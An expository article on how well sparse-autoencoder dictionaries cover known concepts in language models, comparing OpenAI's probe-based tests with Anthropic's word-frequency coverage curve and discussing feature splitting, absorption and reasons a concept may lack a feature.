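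The average also doesn't show how many concepts the dictionary covers. Two dictionaries could both score 0.35 even if one is nearly perfect on half the tasks and useless on the rest, while the other is mediocre on all of them. Gao and colleagues set no threshold below which a concept counts as found, so their test doesn't give a percentage of concepts covered.

### Results for GPT-2 small and GPT-4

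The most detailed results come from GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries for it with different numbers of features and different values of $k$, the number of features active per token. Larger dictionaries generally scored better. Increasing $k$ improved scores at first but then worsened them, as at $k = 512$, where many features are active on a large share of all tokens. TopK dictionaries generally beat ReLU dictionaries, the type that Anthropic used, and both did much better than the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Dictionaries for later layers scored better than those for earlier ones.

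For GPT-4, the paper shows training curves for dictionaries of 128,000, 1 million and 16 million features. The dictionaries' scores improved throughout training, even though the autoencoders never had access to the labels, and were better than the 0.600 that Gao and colleagues got from the residual stream's coordinates. That baseline is the only GPT-4 score given as a number, since the dictionaries' results appear only as curves, with a breakdown by task for the largest dictionary.

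The baseline loss of 0.600 is easy to beat. A probe would get that loss by giving the right answer a probability of 55% every time, which is barely better than guessing on balanced data.

The largest dictionary began to develop features useful for the tasks only after about 10 billion of its 40 billion training tokens. Gao and colleagues lacked the computing power to train it to convergence, where further training brings almost no improvement, so a longer run might well have improved its scores. Comparisons of the three GPT-4 dictionaries therefore partly reflect how fully each was trained, not just its size. Gao and colleagues call the metric "quite noisy" and suggest using more and better tasks.

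### Picking the best of 16 million features

With 16 million features to choose from, some will predict the labels by luck. A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows by how much. Suppose a task has 1,000 examples, half of them yes and half no, and every feature's value is random noise. A typical feature would have a correlation of about 0.03 with the labels, positive or negative. The largest of $N$ such correlations on $n$ examples is roughly

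$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

which is about 0.18 for 16 million features and about 0.15 for 131,072. The formula slightly overstates both. Real features also overlap with one another, so they offer fewer independent chances of a lucky match than their number suggests.

Luck lowers a task's loss by roughly $(\ln N)/n$. With 1,000 examples, this is 0.017 for the larger dictionary and 0.012 for the smaller, so neither would get far below 0.69 by luck. The number of examples matters much more than the size of the dictionary. With only 100 examples, luck alone could bring the larger dictionary's loss down to about 0.53, well below the baseline of 0.600. Gao and colleagues don't state how large their datasets were, or whether they chose the best feature and scored it on different examples. Choosing the feature on one half of the data and scoring it on the other would remove the problem.

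Lucky matches can't explain why the scores kept improving during training. A dictionary has all its features from the first step, when their directions are random, so lucky matches are about as likely at the start of training as at the end. They could explain a small part of any advantage that a large dictionary has over a small one.

Another safeguard is to check whether the best feature is far ahead of the others, because a feature that came first by luck would rarely have a clear lead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a search for features that detect a word's first letter. The researchers chose the best feature in two ways, by fitting one-feature probes and by finding the feature whose direction was closest to that of an ordinary probe. The two methods gave nearly identical results, and for most letters one feature was the obvious match.

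### Features that match the dataset rather than the concept

Fresh examples do not help if a quirk of the whole dataset gives away the answer. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found several such datasets. They assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, including ones for the 21 phrases and six occupations that OpenAI used, and tested Google's published dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they found the best single feature in a dictionary of about 131,000 and had GPT-4o describe what it responds to.

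The same feature was the best on three tasks about news topics, and it separated the texts almost perfectly. Its description mentioned mathematical and programming notation, which has nothing to do with news. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was separating the texts by length. On a task that asked whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text, the best feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT examples were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

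OpenAI's 61 tasks also include news topics and the detection of machine-written text. Gao and colleagues do not report checking what the best features for these tasks respond to, so some of the low losses could have similar causes. A larger dictionary has more features that might happen to correlate with such a quirk.

A feature can also be narrower than the concept. The best feature for "living room" almost perfectly separated English texts containing the phrase from those without it. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its performance fell to little better than chance, and it was not active on the French phrase. A test in English alone would have made this feature for an English phrase look like a feature for living rooms.

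### Single features and ordinary probes

Gao and colleagues compared their features with single coordinates of the residual stream. An ordinary probe is a more demanding comparison because it learns a weight for every coordinate and can therefore use any direction in the space. A feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so the one-feature probe is a special case of the ordinary one. With enough examples, the ordinary probe can't do worse, so the important result is how far the best feature falls short of it.

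Kantamneni and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen yes example above a randomly chosen no example. A probe that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1. The table shows some of their results for Gemma 2 9B. They chose these features for being interesting, so the rows are not a representative sample.

| Task | Description of the best feature | Best feature | Ordinary probe |
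|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | living rooms and parlours | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Does the athlete play basketball? | basketball teams and players | 0.943 | 0.995 |
| Is the message spam? | text messaging | 0.907 | 0.999 |
| Did a person or ChatGPT write the text? | numerical data | 0.816 | 0.975 |
| Is the question about someone's beliefs? | status or condition in technical contexts | 0.638 | 0.985 |

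The last row shows a gap in a dictionary, because the ordinary probe can easily read the information from the activations, yet no single feature carries much of it. The ordinary probe reached only 0.695 on a task about commonsense questions. If no feature did well on that task, the more likely explanation would be that the information is hard to read from that layer. Gao and colleagues report no ordinary probes on GPT-4, so a high loss on one of their tasks could mean either that the dictionary has a gap or that the information is hard to read.

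Using more features at once did not improve on ordinary methods overall. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on up to 128 features and added them to a set of five ordinary methods, then used validation data to choose the best method for each task. They chose the feature-based probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. The feature-based probes also did not help overall when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some of the labels were wrong. Dictionary size made little difference, whereas larger dictionaries generally did better in OpenAI's tests on GPT-2 small. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models and the types of probe were different.

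Incorrect labels can also limit a feature's score. One of OpenAI's 61 tasks uses CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and was often right where it disagreed with the label. CoLA marks "He will can go" as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels they checked, and native speakers in an earlier study had disagreed with 13%. If 13% of the labels were wrong at random, even a perfect feature would have a loss of about 0.39. On the sentences whose labels the language models rejected, the feature did considerably better than an ordinary probe trained on CoLA, so agreement with the labels isn't always the best measure of a feature.

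In a real model, a gap between features and probes might arise because the model doesn't store the concept as one direction. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) removed that possibility by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with 4,096 features, and measured how well each feature detected the known direction closest to its own. They used the F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. The best type of autoencoder scored about 0.88, while ordinary probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent concepts. Allowing more features to be active at once increased sensitivity but reduced specificity.

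Every concept in that data was given its own direction, so the shortfall must come from the autoencoders. Their size may explain part of it, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately gave them fewer features than there were concepts, which they believe is also true of dictionaries of real models. A high loss in OpenAI's test is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 lacks a direction for the concept.

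Some studies have reported that feature-based probes do better than ordinary ones. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, recommend giving both kinds of probe the same information before comparing them. In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, feature-based probes won on 2.2% of datasets when both kinds used only the last token, 19.6% when only the feature-based probes could use every token, and 8.7% when both could. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that unequal information doesn't explain every disagreement between studies, which also differ in their models, data and classifiers.

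### How the two companies' tests differ

To test for the fictional element tavrium with OpenAI's method, someone would collect several hundred passages that mention it and as many that do not. The choice of the second group matters as much here as it does in scoring explanations. If that group were random text, a general feature for metals might get a low loss, although the rater in Anthropic's list procedure would reject it. Only a more specific feature would get a low loss if the group were passages about other lens metals.

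OpenAI's test avoids several of the errors that make the list procedure report a concept as missing when the dictionary has a feature for it. The test covers every feature, not just the five most active on one token, so a tavrium feature in sixth place would still be a candidate. It also uses no explanations, so a vague one can't cause a good feature to be missed.

OpenAI's test also takes sensitivity into account. The tavrium feature with a specificity of 75% and a sensitivity of only 30% could still pass the list procedure. But if the test used equal numbers of passages with and without tavrium, a probe using only whether that feature was active would have a loss of 0.66, hardly better than guessing.

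The tests can also give different results when several narrow features share a concept. Suppose five features are each active on a different fifth of the tavrium passages and on nothing else. Together they identify tavrium perfectly. The list procedure accepts a feature for part of a concept, so any one of them could count as a match. A probe given only whether one of the five was active would have a loss of 0.62, and OpenAI's test would make the concept look almost absent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem for a different task, recognising whether a question is answerable. The method builds groups of up to five features, each time combining the 50 best smaller groups with the 500 best single features. This adds many more candidates, which increases the chance of a lucky match.

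Because of these differences, nobody can convert a loss on OpenAI's tasks into a percentage like Anthropic's figure for the London boroughs, or use the two results to rank the dictionaries.

### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* offers a reason why dictionaries do worse than ordinary probes at detecting concepts. The concept has already been chosen, so a researcher who can collect labelled examples of it can train a probe directly on the model's activations. A dictionary's reconstruction contains less information than those activations, so a probe that relies on it is at a disadvantage. The paper discusses a benchmark of 500 concepts in which four other methods, including ordinary probes and asking a language model, did better than sparse autoencoders.

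According to *Position*, dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. In one example, researchers studying a language model as it wrote a rhyming couplet found a "rabbit" feature active at the end of the first line, before the model wrote the second line, which ended in "rabbit". They probably would not have trained a probe for rabbits beforehand. *Position* argues that poor results on known concepts are no reason to give up on dictionaries as a tool for discovery, but it does not rule out good results on such concepts and cites some recent ones.

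This argument weakens the case against dictionaries but not the case for coverage tests. These tests use known concepts because researchers can't check any others, and a dictionary that misses many known concepts will probably miss similar unknown ones. *Position* points out that researchers can test a concept after a dictionary suggests it, and so catch an unreliable feature. They can't do this for concepts the dictionary never suggests. How often a dictionary misses known concepts gives some indication of how often it misses unknown ones, provided the two groups are about equally specific and common.

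## Measuring coverage against dictionary size and word frequency

Only Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet gives the percentage of a list that was covered, since OpenAI's test gives an average loss. Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries covered more concepts. Concepts whose names occur more often in text were also more likely to have their own feature, and this relationship was surprisingly regular.

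### Boroughs and elements

The largest dictionary had features for about 60% of the London boroughs, or about 19 of 32. Templeton and colleagues do not say which ones, and they give no borough figure for the two smaller dictionaries, so readers can't check whether the missing boroughs are the obscure ones or how quickly coverage rose with dictionary size.

Finding features for 19 of the 32 London boroughs is a weak basis for predicting results on other lists. Even if the boroughs were a random sample from a large set of similar places, a 95% confidence interval for the share of that set with features would run from about 42% to 74%. But all of them are in one city, and English-language text mentions London far more often than most places, so a list of districts in Lima or Jakarta could easily come out below that range.

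The pattern was clearer for the chemical elements. Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had features in the dictionary, and those that appear rarely or never did not. When Anthropic announced the study, it named lithium as an element with a feature. Templeton and colleagues published graphs of their results for elements, cities, animals and foods, but no table of which items had features.

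The researchers show some individual features for people and places. The smallest dictionary has features for California, Los Angeles and Kobe Bryant, the middle one for Richard Feynman and Amelia Earhart, and the largest for Rwanda and Iceland. These examples don't establish a progression from common to rare concepts, because they only show which dictionary the researchers were looking at. The feature they show for Canada also comes from the largest dictionary, and Canada is surely a more common topic than Amelia Earhart. Evidence for a progression has to come from the graphs.

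### The frequency curve

Templeton and colleagues estimated how often the name of each concept on the four lists occurs per token of text, then checked whether each dictionary had a dedicated feature for that concept. Coverage rose from very few of the rarest concepts to nearly all of the most common, following an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) when they plotted frequency on a logarithmic scale.

A dictionary's threshold frequency is the frequency at which a concept has a 50% chance of having a dedicated feature. It was roughly the same for all four categories. Larger dictionaries had lower thresholds, meaning they had features for rarer concepts.

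In all three dictionaries, the threshold was slightly below $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of live features. With a million live features, for example, a concept would have an even chance of having its own feature if its name occurred a little less than once in a million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each frequency by the dictionary's $N$, the three curves nearly coincided.

They give no formula for the curve, but a standard one with this shape is

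$$P(f) = \frac{1}{1 + (f_0/f)^{s}}, \qquad f_0 = \frac{c}{N}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the chance that a concept of frequency $f$ has a dedicated feature, and $s$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The threshold frequency is $f_0 = c/N$, where $N$ is the number of live features and $c$ is a constant slightly below 1. The chance therefore depends only on the product $fN$, so a concept that is half as common needs twice as many live features for the same chance.

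The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. The threshold therefore fell about 11-fold, rather than the 32-fold expected from total dictionary size.

One example is a concept that occurs once in 3 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues did not publish $c$ or $s$, so the last two rows of the table use the formula with an assumed $c = 0.8$ and two guesses for $s$.

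| | Smallest dictionary | Middle dictionary | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in total | 1.05 million | 4.2 million | 33.6 million |
| Live features | 1.03 million | 2.7 million | 11.7 million |
| Frequency × live features | 0.34 | 0.91 | 3.9 |
| Chance of a feature if $s = 1$ | 30% | 53% | 83% |
| Chance of a feature if $s = 2$ | 15% | 56% | 96% |

The smallest dictionary would probably have no feature for this concept, the middle one would have about an even chance of having one, and the largest would probably have one. Changing the guesses would change the percentages, especially for the smallest and largest dictionaries, but not this order.

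### Why coverage depends on the list

The curve also implies that a dictionary's coverage percentage depends on how common the listed items are. If the items' frequencies were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between once in 100,000 tokens and once in a billion, and the threshold were exactly $1/N$, the three dictionaries would cover about 25%, 36% and 52% of the list. All three would cover nearly all of a list of household words that each occur once in 10,000 tokens.

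The same reasoning suggests that about 60% of the borough names occur more often than roughly once in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues report no frequencies for the boroughs, but anyone with a large body of web text could test this guess. Counting the names would be difficult because Camden is also a city in New Jersey, Enfield is also a make of rifle, and people usually shorten "Richmond upon Thames" to "Richmond", which is also the capital of Virginia. Without such counts, the borough result is consistent with the curve but isn't independent evidence for it.

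### Zipf's law and the order of learning

Templeton and colleagues speculate that there is a connection with Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the $n$th most frequent item in a population occurs about $1/n$ times as often as the most frequent one. If a dictionary learned concepts strictly in order of frequency, the concept for its millionth feature would be ten times rarer than the concept for its hundred-thousandth. The rarest concept in a dictionary with $N$ features would then have a frequency proportional to $1/N$, which is consistent with the three curves.

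Zipf's law explains how the threshold changes with dictionary size, but not why it is so close to $1/N$ rather than $10/N$ or $0.1/N$. Suppose the $n$th concept occurs with frequency $C/n$. The frequencies of 11.7 million concepts then add up to an average of about $17C$ concepts per token. The observed threshold requires $C$ to be about 1, or about 17 concepts per token. That is possible, since fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, but a $C$ of 10 would also fit under that limit.

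Why would a dictionary learn concepts in order of frequency? Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple model. Suppose concept $i$ is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. Whenever it is present, the autoencoder has a loss of 1 if it has no feature for the concept. If it does have one, the reconstruction is perfect and the only loss is the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is less than 1 in this example. Adding the feature therefore reduces the average loss by

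$$p_i(1-\lambda)$$

The reduction is greatest for the most common concepts, so the best use of $N$ features is to give one to each of the $N$ most common concepts.

Michaud and colleagues assume that concepts have directions at right angles to one another and that each feature responds to only one concept. They acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both assumptions. Their model also predicts a sharp cut-off, with a feature for every concept above the threshold and none below it, whereas the measured curve rises gradually. Concepts presumably differ in ways other than frequency, such as how strongly the language model represents them. These differences would blur the cut-off, as would errors in the word counts and the rater's verdicts. Michaud and colleagues note that their model agrees with Anthropic's result, but they did not repeat the test.

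### Errors in the word counts

Templeton and colleagues measured frequency by searching for a name with a space on each side, in text that stood in for the dictionaries' training data. This method counts some words unrelated to the concept. For example, it counts the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal, which makes the metal look far more common than it is. If the dictionary had no feature for the metal, lead would appear to be a common concept without a feature.

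The search also misses many genuine mentions. In the sentence "The alloy contains copper, zinc and tin." it finds only zinc, because punctuation follows "copper" and "tin". It also misses plurals, which matters for foods because people write "apples" at least as readily as "apple". It doesn't count mentions in other languages, although many of the features respond to several languages, or passages about a concept that never name it. Templeton and colleagues note that many country features are active when a text describes the country, not only when it names it.

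These errors have little effect on the comparison between dictionaries. All three use the same list with the same counts, so an error misplaces a concept in the same way on all three curves. The position of the threshold is less certain. If the search found only half of the true mentions, a measured threshold of $0.8/N$ would really be $1.6/N$, which is above $1/N$ instead of slightly below it. It is best to treat $1/N$ as correct to within a factor of two or three.

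### Rare features that count as dead

The number of live features also has an error, because working features for rare concepts can count as dead. The error is worst in the largest dictionary. Suppose a feature is active only on a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens, close to that dictionary's threshold. By the Poisson formula for rare events, the chance that the concept never occurs in the 10-million-token sample is

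$$e^{-10/12} \approx 0.43$$

A good feature for this concept would therefore have about a 43% chance of counting as dead. For a concept that occurs once in 3 million tokens, the chance is about 4%, so this affects the smaller dictionaries' counts much less. This calculation is not in the paper.

The largest dictionary may therefore have more working features than the published count. If it had 15 million, $1/N$ would be once in 15 million tokens instead of once in 12 million. This shift is small on a logarithmic scale that covers several powers of ten, and the three curves would still lie close together. But, as with the missed mentions, the true threshold would be higher relative to $1/N$ than the published graph shows.

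With only one training run for each size, chance may also have affected which concepts near the threshold have features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, a 2025 position paper, offers some evidence from artificial data with concepts of different frequencies. As dictionaries grew, the link between how common a feature was and how reliably it recurred across runs became stronger. If real dictionaries behave the same way, coverage of the rare concepts found only in the largest dictionary is the most likely to change from run to run.

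### Whose training text matters

A concept could lack a feature because it was rare in the text used to train Claude 3 Sonnet. The model might then represent it only weakly, leaving little for any dictionary to find. Or the concept might be rare only in the text used to train the dictionary. The model could then represent it well, but the dictionary would have had too few examples to learn a feature for it.

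Templeton and colleagues could not separate these explanations because the two bodies of text were so similar that a name rare in one was generally rare in the other. Separating them would require changing a name's frequency in one body of text while keeping it fixed in the other, for instance by training a second dictionary on the same model with many added passages about the missing boroughs. If most of those boroughs then gained features, the gaps would have come from the dictionary's text rather than the model's.

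Later work gives some support to the idea that a dictionary's training text affects its coverage. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained specialized sparse autoencoders on text from a particular subject area, which they selected with a search system. They report that this way of choosing text works well, and that a training objective called tilted empirical risk minimization improves the recovery of rare concepts. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also argues for training on a single domain, on the grounds that a dictionary trained on broad text has to use its fixed number of features on the most common patterns, which leaves few for specialised ones.

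These results make it unlikely that frequency in the model's own training text explains the whole effect, but they don't show how much of it this frequency explains for Claude 3 Sonnet. Specialised training gives the autoencoder more examples of the rare concept and, at the same time, removes competition from common concepts in other fields.

### Finer division and new coverage

Some of the additional features in a larger dictionary represent concepts that the smaller one lacked. Others only divide an existing feature into several more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found an example near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, where the smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The same neighbourhood has earthquake features only in the two larger dictionaries, and these look like new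 coverage.

The middle dictionary has 2.7 times as many live features as the smallest, and the largest has 11 times as many. The number of San Francisco features grew about as fast. If every feature in the smallest dictionary had split at this rate, splitting would account for all the additional live features, leaving none for new concepts. The earthquake features show that not every feature split at this rate. But Templeton and colleagues don't estimate how many of the additional features came from splitting overall, and one city is far too small a sample to provide an estimate.

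Whether splitting a feature increases coverage depends on the list. All three dictionaries cover San Francisco on a list of cities, so ten of the eleven San Francisco features in the largest dictionary don't increase coverage of that list. But some of them, such as those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, could increase coverage of a list of places within San Francisco. The same could happen with a list of London boroughs, since a small dictionary could have one feature for London where a larger one has several for its parts.

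More abstract features also seem to become narrower in larger dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has a feature that Anthropic describes as "Descriptions of making weapons or drugs". *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* looked for counterparts to safety-related features and matched this one to a feature of the largest dictionary for descriptions of how to make drugs, often illegal ones. It also matched a feature for the risk of terrorism and other malicious attacks to one for terrorists, rogue groups or states acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These matches are based on written descriptions, so they don't prove that one feature split into others. But counting both pairs as matches could hide the fact that the larger dictionary's feature covers only part of the original concept.

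Michaud and colleagues describe a more extreme possibility, in which a large dictionary uses many of its features on a few common concepts and so has fewer left for rare ones. This could happen if some concepts occupy a shape spanning several dimensions, called a manifold, instead of a single direction. A simple example is a circle on which each point is a different version of the concept. When the researchers trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of features divided it into shorter and shorter arcs.

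Their model assumes that the $i$th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so that Zipf's law corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, and that the loss on a concept with $n$ features is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of concepts with features grows in proportion to dictionary size. If $\beta$ is smaller, subdividing common concepts takes up a growing share of the features. In a simulation where only the most common concept could be subdivided like this, a dictionary with 100 million features had features for only 3 million concepts.

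One might hope that the frequency curve would reveal such waste, but it may not. When $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the number of concepts found is proportional to

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Substituting this number for $i$ in the formula for frequency gives a threshold proportional to $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for artificial concepts shaped like the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions. With that value, the threshold would fall almost exactly in proportion to $1/N$, as it would under Zipf's law with one feature per concept. The overlap of Anthropic's three curves is therefore consistent with a dictionary that covers millions of different concepts, but also with one in which most features subdivide a few common concepts.

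Other evidence makes the wasteful case less likely. When Michaud and colleagues let the artificial concepts vary in strength, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two features for each dimension. A concept with eight dimensions would use about 16 features rather than thousands. They also examined Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and found few features with nearly identical directions, which would be common if many features had divided up the same shape. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste features on a large scale.

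### Evidence from other models

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a repeat of Anthropic's frequency test on a different language model with comparable numbers. The evidence that the threshold is about $1/N$ therefore comes from three dictionaries trained by the same method on one layer of one model. The rule may not apply to OpenAI's largest GPT-4 dictionary, because the two companies' set-ups differ and Gao and colleagues did not test how coverage varies with word frequency. If it did apply, that dictionary's roughly 15 million live features would imply a threshold of about once in 15 million tokens.

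Michaud and colleagues provide the closest thing to a comparison. They ranked the features of two Gemma 2 dictionaries by how often they were active. Between the 100th and the 10,000th feature, frequency fell with rank as a power law, with an exponent of −0.74 in a dictionary of about 16,000 features and −0.57 in one of about 32,000. Under Zipf's law, the exponent would be −1. If concept frequencies in Claude 3 Sonnet had followed these slopes and each concept had one feature, an 11-fold increase in live features would have lowered the frequency threshold only four- to sixfold.

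Michaud and colleagues read the two exponents as values of $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. This looks like a slip, because their formula sets the exponent equal to $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ −0.43 and −0.26. Either way, the slopes don't clearly contradict Anthropic's result, because they describe how often features are active, whereas Anthropic counted how often names occur. Michaud and colleagues warn that splitting and similar effects can distort the relation between the two. The dictionaries are also far smaller than any of Anthropic's three.

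Work on image models supports the finding that larger dictionaries cover more concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compares dictionaries with the concepts of models trained on human-labelled concepts. Larger dictionaries consistently covered those concepts better, although individual features matched them slightly less well because each concept was spread over more features. Allowing more features to be active at once also improved coverage substantially. Anthropic used the same sparsity penalty for all three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, so its curve cannot show whether this second effect occurs there.

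Larger dictionaries do not always do better, however. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that reconstruction error on new images fell steadily with dictionary size when the autoencoders were trained on COCO, a varied collection of everyday scenes. When they were trained on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the error rose with size for two of the three types of autoencoder tested. The experiment measured reconstruction, not coverage, but it suggests that additional features help only if the training data are varied enough.

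The number of live features may also be a poor guide to coverage when comparing different types of autoencoder. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports tests on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench, where the correct directions are known. One method left only two features dead but recovered the directions less accurately than others did. Apparently, a feature can stay active without representing any single concept. The relation between live features and coverage that Templeton and colleagues found may therefore hold only for dictionaries trained in similar ways.

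Outside researchers can now repeat the test with the second version of Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, which includes dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 3. They could run the same lists through dictionaries of several sizes and publish the result for each item, but they would have to estimate word frequencies from other text because Google has not released Gemma's training data. A model with public training data would be better. Researchers could count how often each name appears in that data, train dictionaries on text with different frequencies, and find out whether a name's frequency in the model's training data or in the dictionary's predicts the missing features.

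## Finding out why a concept has no feature

Templeton and colleagues found no feature for about 13 of the 32 London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32. Suppose Havering is one of the 13. Apart from a mistake in the test itself, the failure to find a feature for it has at least six possible causes.

| Possible cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Havering is too rare for this dictionary | A Havering feature appears in a larger dictionary, or in one trained on more text about London |
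| Several broader features specify Havering together | A handful of features identify passages about Havering as well as an ordinary probe does |
| The model represents Havering at another layer | A probe fails at the dictionary's layer but works at a different one |
| Havering is one point in a representation with several dimensions | The directions for the boroughs lie in a small shared space and vary smoothly across it |
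| Havering is in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild | A probe works on the original activations but not on the reconstruction |
| Training happened not to find it | Another run with the same data and settings has a Havering feature |

These causes overlap. For example, if Havering is too rare to have its own feature, the dictionary must either rebuild it from broader features or leave it out of the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues don't report any of these tests for the missing boroughs, so the evidence comes from other models, mostly much smaller, and from artificial data.

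### New information in larger dictionaries

A Havering feature in a larger dictionary might only repeat what several features in the smaller one already expressed, so finding it would not show that the smaller dictionary lacked that information. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, devised a test for this called stitching. They took features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 features for GPT-2 small, added each to a dictionary of 768, and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature added information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

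A feature's direction was a good guide to whether adding it would reduce the error. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the error. Leask and colleagues used this cut-off to move step by step from 768 features to 12,288. At each step they added the new features, then swapped groups of similar old ones for their counterparts. Both operations reduced the error on average, so the smaller dictionaries were missing some information and describing some too coarsely. The cut-off is not universal, since they chose 0.4 for dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B.

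A test that needs less computing keeps the dictionary's size and changes its training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) started with a dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma 2B. They used about 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search the dictionary's original training collection for similar text, and trained the dictionary further on the 13.9 million tokens they found. For comparison, they trained another copy further on the whole collection. They counted a token from physics papers as covered if it was among the ten next tokens that some feature promoted most strongly. The physics dictionary covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the comparison copy did. Coverage in this sense is weaker than having a dedicated feature for each token, because a feature can promote a word without being mainly about it.

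Their tilted training objective, which improved the recovery of rare concepts, gives more weight to badly reconstructed activations. If $L_i$ is the ordinary loss on the $i$th of $n$ activation vectors, the tilted loss is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

The tilted loss approaches the average loss as $t$ approaches zero and the largest loss as $t$ grows. Suppose 99 vectors have a loss of 1 and one vector, from a passage about Havering, has a loss of 5. The Havering vector has 1% of the influence on the next training step with the average loss, and about 97% with the tilted loss at $t = 2$. According to Muhamed and colleagues, using the tilted loss somewhat reduces fine control over individual concepts.

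If training the dictionary further on text about London produced a Havering feature, the model must already have represented Havering in some form. The feature would still need testing on other kinds of text. When Muhamed and colleagues trained a dictionary repeatedly on their small physics sample, its results improved on physics papers but got worse on physics questions and answers, which suggests that it had partly learned the format of the papers.

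### Broader features that add up to Havering

Templeton and colleagues give an example in which two broad features together identify New York City. A feature for outer London boroughs and another for places near Essex could identify Havering in the same way.

The sparsity penalty works against such combinations when a dictionary has features to spare. Suppose the model adds two directions of length 1, at right angles, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features can rebuild the sum at a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ (times $\lambda$). A single feature whose direction is the sum has length $\sqrt{2}$, so it rebuilds the same vector at a penalty of about 1.41 (times $\lambda$). Leask and colleagues illustrate the effect with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each pairing, such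 as blue squares.

A dedicated feature therefore doesn't prove that the concept is a basic unit in the model. To look for smaller parts, Leask and colleagues took the directions of all 49,152 features in a GPT-2 dictionary and trained a second sparse autoencoder on them. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features, about four of which were active for each direction. The parts it found for the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts and five candidate features, GPT-4o-mini chose the right feature 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they may miss much of what is particular to Einstein.

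Someone could collect passages about the London borough of Havering and about its neighbours, then train two probes to tell them apart, one using a handful of dictionary features and the other using the model's activations. If the first probe did as well as the second, the dictionary would contain the information without having a feature dedicated to Havering.

The model could still have a separate direction for Havering that this probe didn't need. One way to check is to subtract the average activation on passages about its neighbours from the average on passages about Havering, then measure how much of the difference the broader features' directions can reconstruct. A large remainder would be evidence against the model representing Havering only as a combination of those features.

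### Features that stay inactive because of absorption

Sometimes the right feature exists but is inactive on the test example. One cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* demonstrates this with four artificial concepts whose directions are at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four features recovered all of them perfectly.

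The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts occur only when the common one was also present. The common concept's feature stopped activating on inputs that contained both, and the rare concept's feature now pointed along the sum of the two concepts' directions. This reduces the penalty in the same way as the blue-square feature does.

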